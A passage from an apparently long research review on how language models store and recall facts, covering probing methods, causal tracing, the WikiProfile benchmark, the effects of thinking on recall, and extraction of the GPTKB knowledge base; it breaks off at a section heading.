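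### Ranking answers from the inside

Most probes of this kind give a verdict on one statement at a time. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted to know whether a model holds facts that its outputs don't reveal, and for that they needed one definition of knowledge that covers both. They take a question, a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and a scoring method S that gives every answer a number. Knowledge of the fact is then

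K = (pairs in which S scores the right answer above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

A model has full knowledge of a fact under a given method when K = 1. It has hidden knowledge when a method that uses its hidden states gives a higher average K than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the six candidate answers are right, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

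| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

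For the fourth column, Gekhman and colleagues asked the model whether each answer was correct. The last column comes from a linear probe, which ranks every pair correctly but gives no answer a probability above one half. It gives "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, so a perfect K can rest on very small differences.

The full study used about 1,700 questions built from Wikidata triples, covering four relations whose answers are hard to guess: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. It tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). Each model answered every question 1,000 times with random variation, which produced wrong answers that the model was prone to give. Another language model graded the answers. If the right answer from Wikidata was not among a model's answers, Gekhman and colleagues added it.

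They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each question, the positive example was the model's correct answer and the negative was an incorrect answer it gave under more random sampling. They used the model's own wrong answers because invented ones tend to be improbable, and a probe trained on those might learn to detect improbable text. They used only questions the model had answered correctly because, if the wrong answers came mostly from other questions, the probe might learn to detect questions the model cannot answer without learning which answer is right.

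The probe had a higher average K than all three output-based scores for every model and relation. Its average lead over the best of them was 40% in relative terms (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). The best output-based score always came from asking the model to judge an answer, and Llama's gap is small because this worked so well for it. Llama can often recognise a right answer that it would be unlikely to write.

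### Answers that never came out

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in cases that made up 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The published counts for the spouse questions imply an average of more than 200 distinct answers per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. The cases also matter in practice. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy reached 32.0% when the list always included the right answer. Gemma had the widest gap in K but gained the least from this, reaching 27.6%, because a large improvement in ranking does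 not always bring the right answer to the top.

The true gap may be smaller than the study measured, for two reasons. The definition compares the probe with every possible score based on outputs, but the study tried only three, and none of them was trained on labelled answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions. They kept the test facts out of that set, so the probe can't have learned the answers, but it may have learned what right answers look like. Some record labels and manufacturers, for example, are right for many subjects. The right answers in the training set also matched Wikidata's wording exactly, as do the ones Gekhman and colleagues added to the test. Running the same probe on the answers without the questions would show how much these patterns help.

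The definition also covers every wording of a question, but the study used only one. A probe's ranking might change with the wording, as BERT's answers do.

### Looking for truth without labels

A probe that needs labelled answers is hard to use where people don't know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

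The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves a hidden state for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, so that a probe can't just detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

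(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that sits on the fence. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 for both gives 0 + 0.25. No label appears anywhere in the formula. (It doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues took whichever gave the higher accuracy.)

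Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the prompt. For UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. We can learn little about stored facts from these results, because most of the datasets test things like identifying the sentiment of a film review or the topic of a text.

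The more serious problem is that many things besides truth satisfy the formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, give a short proof. Take any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters, and call its value r. A probe with p⁺ = r and p⁻ = 1 − r has a loss of

(r − r)² + min(r, 1 − r)² = 0

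which is the lowest possible. So the loss cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for letter counts.

The proof doesn't establish that training would find such a probe, so the researchers tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes predicted the added word perfectly. When the researchers replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

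A probe trained with labels still worked in these experiments, so the information about the review was present, but the unsupervised method had found a more prominent feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem, because representing what different people believe helps a model predict the text they write. They also acknowledge that their probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the final word, a simpler feature than her opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method and also identifies its weak point as the assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the subtraction.

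### Negations, typos and translations

Truth probes trained on labelled statements can also fail on new kinds of statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one proposed by Azaria and Mitchell, using LLaMA 30b. They trained it on statements about animals, cities and other topics, and tested it on a topic it had not seen. The probe on the last layer correctly classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts, but only 40.8% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than chance.

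A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 17% there, so this one responded to the word to some extent. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts to the training set, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The score on negated facts rose only to 52.6%. They conclude that the probe had learned something that correlates with truth in simple statements but not elsewhere. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they argue that accuracy alone can't identify a model's beliefs, and that a candidate representation of belief should also be coherent, for example across negations.

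Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether the probe or the hidden states are at fault when a probe fails on altered statements. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, reordering the words to sound like Yoda, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. For each type of change, they trained a new probe and tested it on statements changed the same way. They reason that if a probe trained on misspelled statements still can't separate true ones from false ones, the hidden states no longer keep the two apart.

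They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | the tokens before it))

where u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the statement. The value is low for text that the model finds predictable. On the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity tracked how often the statements' phrases occurred in that text.

Each probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one (the AUC). For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was at least 0.96 on a set of simple statements, and it fell as perplexity rose. The same happened with three kinds of probe and on three other datasets. The drop varied widely among the ten models, from almost none in Gemma 3 4B to a steep one in Llama 3.1 70B. True and false statements became harder to separate at about the same rate whether or not the model could classify them correctly in an ordinary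 exam format.

Haller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording. The evidence supports the narrower claim that altering the text can keep a model from accessing a fact. A typo in a city's name can prevent a model from recognising the city, and then the hidden states will lack the fact, although the parameters can still supply it when the spelling is right. Users may well encounter this failure, but it doesn't show how the fact is stored. They also acknowledge that some of their alterations are unnatural. One adds stray punctuation, which users are unlikely to type.

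Negation, unlike the other changes, did not affect the AUC, so Haller and colleagues attribute the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported to the trained probe. But when every statement in a set is negated, a probe can succeed by classifying the original statement and reversing the answer, even if the hidden states don't encode "not". A set that mixed plain and negated statements would be more informative.

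There is also some doubt about what a successful truth probe detects. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that such probes pick up the model's own judgement, which can be wrong. That would help someone studying what a model has stored, since models can store falsehoods too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, which would be less useful. Gekhman and colleagues partly guard against this problem by choosing wrong answers that the model itself had produced.

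### Tracing where a fact comes from

Probes can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. Causal tracing tests for use by changing the hidden states and watching the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain the method, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. In a third run, the noise stays, but the researcher copies one hidden state from the first run back into its place. The tracing effect is

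p(Seattle, with noise and the restored state) − p(Seattle, with noise)

If restoring a state recovers most of the answer's original probability, that state carried information about the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of these effects. On average, the strongest effects came from the MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. MLPs process each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens.

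That map suggested where to change a fact. ROME, an editing method from the same earlier work, rewrites the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. Its default for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, is layer 6. Hase and colleagues checked whether the map predicts where such edits work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and tried to replace each with a falsehood, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They edited at nine different layers and scored each attempt as

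(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer.

At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was no relation. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages overstate the layer's importance, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer but the last, which left little variation to explain. But the result held in harder conditions, when Hase and colleagues used four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when they scored the edits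 on reworded prompts or on side effects for similar subjects.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) reports that the layers where causal tracing locates a fact do not predict which layers are best to edit. It suggests that many layers could hold a given fact and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute. In a knowledge base, by contrast, a curator corrects an entry where it is stored. The finding does not refute the tracing results, because tracing locates the hidden states that carry a fact while the model reads a prompt, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights can alter the answer.

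### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

Hase and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so there would be knowledge to locate. But a model can complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain" by inferring it from "Madrid". A trace of that prompt may show how the model handles a revealing name, and an average over hundreds of prompts will mix such cases with recall of stored facts.

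In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) present PRISM, a procedure for building a dataset for a particular model that separates four kinds of prediction: exact recall of a fact, answers from a heuristic, guesses, and ordinary text completion that involves no fact. They then ran causal tracing and a second method, which follows the flow of information between tokens, on each kind.

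Experiments confirmed that the MLPs in the middle layers matter most for exact recall. For guesses and heuristics, the MLPs in the late layers were critical at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its answer. A correct answer based on a name cue can therefore leave a different trace from one the model recalled.

Internal traces can help distinguish recalled facts from correct answers reached in other ways, which LAMA's scores cannot do because both count as one point. The traces can't yet be used to test single facts. Saynova and colleagues first had to sort the predictions by other means, so any sorting mistakes carry over into the comparison, and a difference between groups may not be clear enough to classify one answer. But researchers can use the traces to check a behavioural filter such as LAMA-UHN. If the filter works, the answers that survive it should have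 internal traces more like those of recall.

### What it takes to look inside

Internal evidence is most useful when a model's behaviour is uninformative or ambiguous. A thousand wrong answers to a question would suggest that a model has never learned the fact, but a probe can give reason to doubt that. Internal evidence can also help distinguish identical right answers that come from different parts of the network. Both uses depend on behavioural data, either a set of labelled answers or a sorted list of predictions, so internal evidence can't replace tests of the model's outputs.

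Probing also requires access to a model's weights, or at least its hidden states. Farquhar and colleagues could study Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind never released, because they worked there or at Google. Nearly all the other experiments used open models. Computation is another limit. Gekhman and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters because they had to generate 1,000 answers to every question, grade each one and score them in several rounds.

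Outside researchers can usually see only a closed model's answers, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, so they generally have to look for facts that the model holds but fails to give by asking it questions. They can ask it to judge a proposed answer, which was the best of the output-based scoring methods in Gekhman and colleagues' study.

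## Separating storage from recall in frontier models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues look for stored facts using only a model's answers, so their method also works on closed models. A model might get a question wrong because it never stored the fact (the title's empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it (the lost key). An ordinary test score counts both as the same error, though they need different fixes. Training a larger model on more text can add missing facts, while failures of recall call for a better way of using what the model already holds.

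### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for most of the work. The model picked out names, dates and other possible answers, wrote the questions, and dropped any fact whose questions were ambiguous when checked with a web search. That left 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

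One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded this. One gives the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and lets the model continue. The other gives the same text and then asks for the bassist's name. Four more questions omit the text. Two are direct and ask who the bassist was, and two are reverse and ask which band Paterson formed with the others. Each pair has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one closer to ordinary speech. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of those four, each with three plausible wrong options.

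A model answers every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

Refusals and answers too vague to mark don't count either way. A fact is encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with source text, and known if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four direct and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues ran the encoding test with the model's thinking off, since a model that thinks first might work out the answer from other facts. They ran the knowledge test with thinking both on and off.

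The combinations give five profiles. The table shows how the facts were divided among them for five of the 13 models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
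| Recall failure | Encoded, not known either way | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these failure rates fell to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 on both encoding and recall. Calderon and Yona's August 2026 summary of the work for Google Research still covers the same 13 models, so the figures describe models that newer ones have since overtaken.

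In Calderon and colleagues' tests of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew, while the share of facts that were encoded but not recalled rose. Access to encoded facts also improved with size. The 1-billion-parameter model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the larger ones recalled 24%, 37% and 47%. Calderon and colleagues infer that a larger model stores more facts without necessarily getting better at accessing them, but recall failures became more common among all facts largely because the bigger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall.

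But recall failures seem to persist in large models. Supplying the first token of the right answer fixed 40% to 50% of the errors in 13 of the 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The exceptions were the three weakest models.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have stored most rare facts but have trouble producing them. They compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Kandpal's and Mallen's teams had earlier shown that models do badly on rarely mentioned subjects, and many readers took this to mean that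 the models had not stored those facts. That explanation may still be right for older and smaller models, since the gap in encoding was much larger for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

Calderon and colleagues propose a similar account of the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but fails to answer questions about it in the other. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. They argue that a model that can pick out the right answer must have the reverse link.

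A correct multiple-choice answer doesn't quite establish that a model has stored a fact in the direction the question asks, because the options include the answer. Asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, with Love and Money among the options, a model can start from the band's name and recall its bassist, as it learned to do from Wikipedia, without ever having to get from Paterson to the band. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models trained to answer in both directions seem to store each direction as a separate entry.

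Recognition can also rest on a loose association. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught open models invented facts and then trained them on changed answers. The models began to produce the new answers, but they accepted both the old and the new when asked whether each was correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 did something similar with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. When given the wrong song for a chart position, they were less likely to reject it if it had held that position in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten.

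Still, models often recognise facts they can no longer recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialised subject, a model's score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice exams held steady or rose slightly. The exams and the quiz cover different facts, so this comparison alone can't show that the model still recognised the quiz answers it no longer produced.

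### One success against four

A fact needs only one success in two tries to count as encoded, but four successes in four to count as known. Part of the gap between encoding and recall therefore comes from the rules. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the Wikipedia text, and that the results are independent. It would then have encoded

1 − 0.1² = 99%

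of the facts and would know

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

of them. That looks very much like GPT-5's result, yet this invented model answers every kind of question equally well.

The same arithmetic can produce a small gap between popular and rare facts in encoding and a large one in recall. The first two rows of the table differ only in the chance of passing each question.

| Facts | Chance of passing each question | Encoded | Known |
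|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, invented model | 95% | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| Rare, invented model | 85% | 97.8% | 52.2% |
| Popular, Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 99.5% | 84.6% of encoded facts |
| Rare, Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 94.5% | 63.3% of encoded facts |

In real results, a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, so the rules must produce a smaller gap than in the invented example. The published figures for GPT-5 give a rough idea of the rules' effect. GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts when it had to pass all four questions, but the figure would have been 17% if only the two direct questions had counted. About half of the failures therefore come from requiring the reverse direction as well.

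Calderon and colleagues chose the two rules deliberately. They reason that reproducing a fact once shows that a model has stored it, whereas someone who knows a fact should be able to give it whichever way the question is asked. That is a fair requirement for a model meant to replace a knowledge base, since a knowledge base can answer from either end of a triple. But the size of the recall problem depends on this requirement, and the problem is smaller for users who mostly ask direct questions.

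They checked several of their other choices:

- **Pass mark.** They tried five other thresholds, up to 0.99. Encoding in the strongest models stayed close to saturation, and thinking was still needed for more than 10% of facts. The threshold sets how many of the eight answers must be right, so this check doesn't test the effect of the one-success and four-success rules.
- **Number of answers.** Resampling showed that with eight answers per question, the share of questions passed was stable to within about half a point.
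- **Marking.** GPT-5 re-marked 4,160 answers and agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 98.2%.
- **Faulty questions.** They inspected 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. In a further 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, they found three errors.

Faulty questions are therefore unlikely to explain many of the failures, though one faulty question out of the four is enough to make a fact count as unknown.

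### Clues in the source text

The text before the answer has a median length of 100 words, and a model might guess the answer from it. Cao and colleagues had found that BERT could often fill in a masked answer from the rest of a paragraph. The WikiProfile text never contains the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to keep only answers that were hard to guess. Roughly 12,000 of about 33,700 candidates passed the checks.

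Gemma 3 1B, the weakest model, passed the encoding test on only 14.3% of facts, so the text can't have given away many answers to a model of that size. But a stronger model makes better guesses from the same clues and could pass the test on more facts it had never stored. A good control would use events from after a model's training ended. For example, one WikiProfile question asks where the owner of a fossil called Apex lent it in December 2024. A model trained only on earlier text could pass the encoding test on that fact only by guessing.

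Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge other researchers have detected in internal states may also consist of facts that a suitable context would help the model recall. This is plausible, but a trained probe and a passage of source text both give the model help that an ordinary question doesn't, and each may add information of its own.

### Facts beyond Wikipedia

All the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text. Calderon and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for other material.

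*The Future of Facts* tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For older and less widely reported events, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage, they could verify answers they couldn't produce, and with more still they could do both. They did not fully reach that last stage for lottery numbers in any year. So even strong models have not stored some facts, or at least cannot retrieve them with either kind of question. Basketball scores from around 2013 were an intermediate case, in which GPT 5.4 gave the right score for half of the games, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

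*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 1,400 questions about obscure facts to estimate how many parameters undisclosed models have. It relies on the number of stored facts rising in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Its questions are hard to guess. A founding year, for instance, could be any of about 500 plausible years, which takes about

log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits

to specify. If the strongest models had already stored nearly everything, a method like this couldn't tell their sizes apart. Larger models might also be better at recall, so a higher score need not mean that they store more.

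The measured failure rate also depends on whether a test accepts any one verified answer or requires all of them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which sources give several accounts. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer 97% to 98% of the time. Giving every verified answer was much harder, and the best open-weight model did so for 52% of questions.

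### Wording and the 104 null results

Calderon and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a question affected the results. They compared the Wikipedia-like wording with the natural one for each of the 13 models, with and without thinking, on direct and reverse questions, each asked as an open question and as multiple choice. None of the 104 tests showed a significant difference after correction for the false positives expected from running many tests.

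This seems to contradict the rewording studies, in which answers to the same question often changed. But the 104 tests compare success rates between wordings, and these rates can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each wording, but only 70 correctly in both. The success rate is 80% both times, so the test finds no difference, although 20 answers have changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Only the 70 facts it gets right both times could count as known, so wording would lower the share of known facts without affecting the test result.

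Faghih and colleagues found that averages stayed steady while answers changed. They add that because models often answer a paraphrase correctly after getting the original question wrong, a drop on reworded questions isn't good evidence that a model had memorised the benchmark.

WikiProfile could also have missed a real difference of a few points. With about 2,000 facts and a success rate near 70%, a single difference would have to reach roughly 5.5 points to remain significant after the correction, if the tests treated the two wordings as separate samples. The questions were less ambiguous than usual because a search-based check had removed the ambiguous ones, and each result is the majority of eight answers, which smooths out some of the variation a single answer would show.

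Paraphrasing questions can change a model's average accuracy. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports drops of 6 to 10 points for two models with 7 billion parameters on school science questions. Some answers went from wrong to right, but more went from right to wrong.

The form of a request can completely prevent a model from recalling a fact it has stored. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model that had learned facts from declarative sentences answered correctly 99.7% of the time when the prompt had the same form, but never when the prompt was a list. Changing one internal state, which depends on the form of the request, raised the score on list prompts from 0% to 96.3%, so the facts were clearly available even when the model failed to produce them. Putting the state from the list prompt into the declarative prompt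 cut the score there to 2.3%, while a random state of the same size had no effect. Wikipedia facts appear on the web in many forms, which may be why the models in WikiProfile handled changes in wording better.

### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

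Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might simply produce more varied answers, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve a fact it has stored. To test the first, they took the share p̂ of right answers to each question and estimated the chance of getting at least m right in eight new tries:

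P(K ≥ m) = Σ C(8, j) p̂ʲ (1 − p̂)⁸⁻ʲ, with the sum running from j = m to 8.

They then counted the questions for which this chance exceeded one half. More variety should help when m is 1 but not when m is 7, because random variation can't make a model reliably right. In most of the models trained to think, thinking raised the count at every value of m. The Gemma models had no such training and were instead told to reason step by step, which raised the count at low values of m and lowered it at high ones.

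It is less clear whether thinking recovers facts by inference or retrieval. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval because the questions need no chain of reasoning and because encoded facts gain most from thinking. But if the source text helps a model guess a fact, the model may also be able to guess it after some thought, which would produce the same link between encoding and recovery.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined the mechanism more closely. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B two sets of 1,000 factual questions and sampled up to 100 answers to each, with thinking on or off. They measured the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the estimate is

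pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Thinking raised this at every k, and nearly doubled it at some values of k for Qwen3-32B on one set. Questions labelled as complex gained no more than simple ones, though there were few complex questions.

They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy on a single answer still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The model therefore seems to use the extra steps of computation even when the words carry no information. The benefit grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens on one set and then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real thinking.

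The rest appears to come from related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the thinking, removed statements linking the answer to the question, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking turned off. This helped much more than meaningless text of the same length, though the answer's name could still appear elsewhere in the list. Listing nine kings to find the tenth is also close to inferring the answer, so retrieval and inference are hard to separate in such cases.

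Sok and colleagues relate thinking to their own first-token test. With thinking, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one right answer in 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the first token had fixed, compared with 59% of all errors. They treat at least one right answer in 16 as meeting Calderon's criterion for an encoded fact, but this test is looser because Calderon and colleagues excluded thinking from the encoding test to rule out inference.

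Training can make this kind of recall more dependable. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded models for answering TriviaQA questions correctly after reasoning. Scores rose by 9.9% on TriviaQA but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA, whose questions are more obscure. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen right answers that a model already gave occasionally, until the model gave them directly and reliably. This method can't help with a fact that never appears in the model's sampled answers.

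### When thinking hurts

A model may write incorrect facts while thinking, and these can mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each passage of thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions could cause both incorrect facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared passages written for the same question and found a smaller difference in the same direction.

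In a simulation, keeping only passages whose facts were all correct raised accuracy on that set from 27.9% to 31.3%. The filter relied on web search to check the facts, so a model working from memory couldn't apply it.

Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found such cases, as well as errors that thinking corrected, in Qwen3 models of several sizes on TriviaQA. Giving a model longer to think doesn't reliably help either. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Grok-3 mini invented fewer answers when it thought longer, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash invented more. In *The Future of Facts*, greater reasoning effort barely changed how well the models could produce prices, scores and lottery numbers.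 Turning thinking on is a different change from adding more of it, and an isolated lottery number has few related facts that could help a model recall it.

The risk is clearest when there is nothing to recall. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. Reasoning models were more likely to decline when asked directly whether the thing existed, but they invented more answers to other kinds of questions.

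## Extracting a whole knowledge base from a model

All the tests so far begin with a list of facts that somebody chose, so they can't show what a model would write about a subject that isn't on the list. In the most literal test of the knowledge-base claim, researchers instead ask the model to write out everything it knows as triples, which they store in a database and inspect.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, extracted a knowledge base on the scale of existing ones from GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. They called it GPTKB.

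### From one engineer to 100 million triples

The procedure starts from a single seed subject. Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945. They ask the model for every fact it knows about him, as triples. They suggest 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 to 10 for obscure ones, and ask for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.

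The program prompts the same model again to identify which objects in those triples are names of particular things. It discards dates and descriptive phrases and adds MIT and Everett, Massachusetts, to a queue. It then prompts the model about each name in the queue, collects the new names from the answers, and repeats. It reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues stopped it at a depth of ten, when it had prompted the model about 5.8 million names and obtained facts about 2.9 million.

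The last stage merges duplicates. The model had invented 788,000 names for relations, including both "instanceOf" and "isA". Starting with the commonest, the program compared each name with the more common ones and merged it into the most similar if their similarity exceeded

1.4 × log f / log f_max, kept between 0.75 and 0.95

where f is how often the model used the name and f_max is the count for the commonest name, about three million. A relation that appears 20,000 times needs a similarity of about 0.93, and one that appears 1,000 times needs only 0.75. Rare names therefore merge easily, sometimes wrongly. In a later database built this way, "founder" and "founder of" became one relation, though they point in opposite directions.

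Hu and colleagues merged entries for people only if they had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% identical triples. They didn't merge entries for other kinds of entity, so the river Elbe has five. Three give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km.

### How much of it is true

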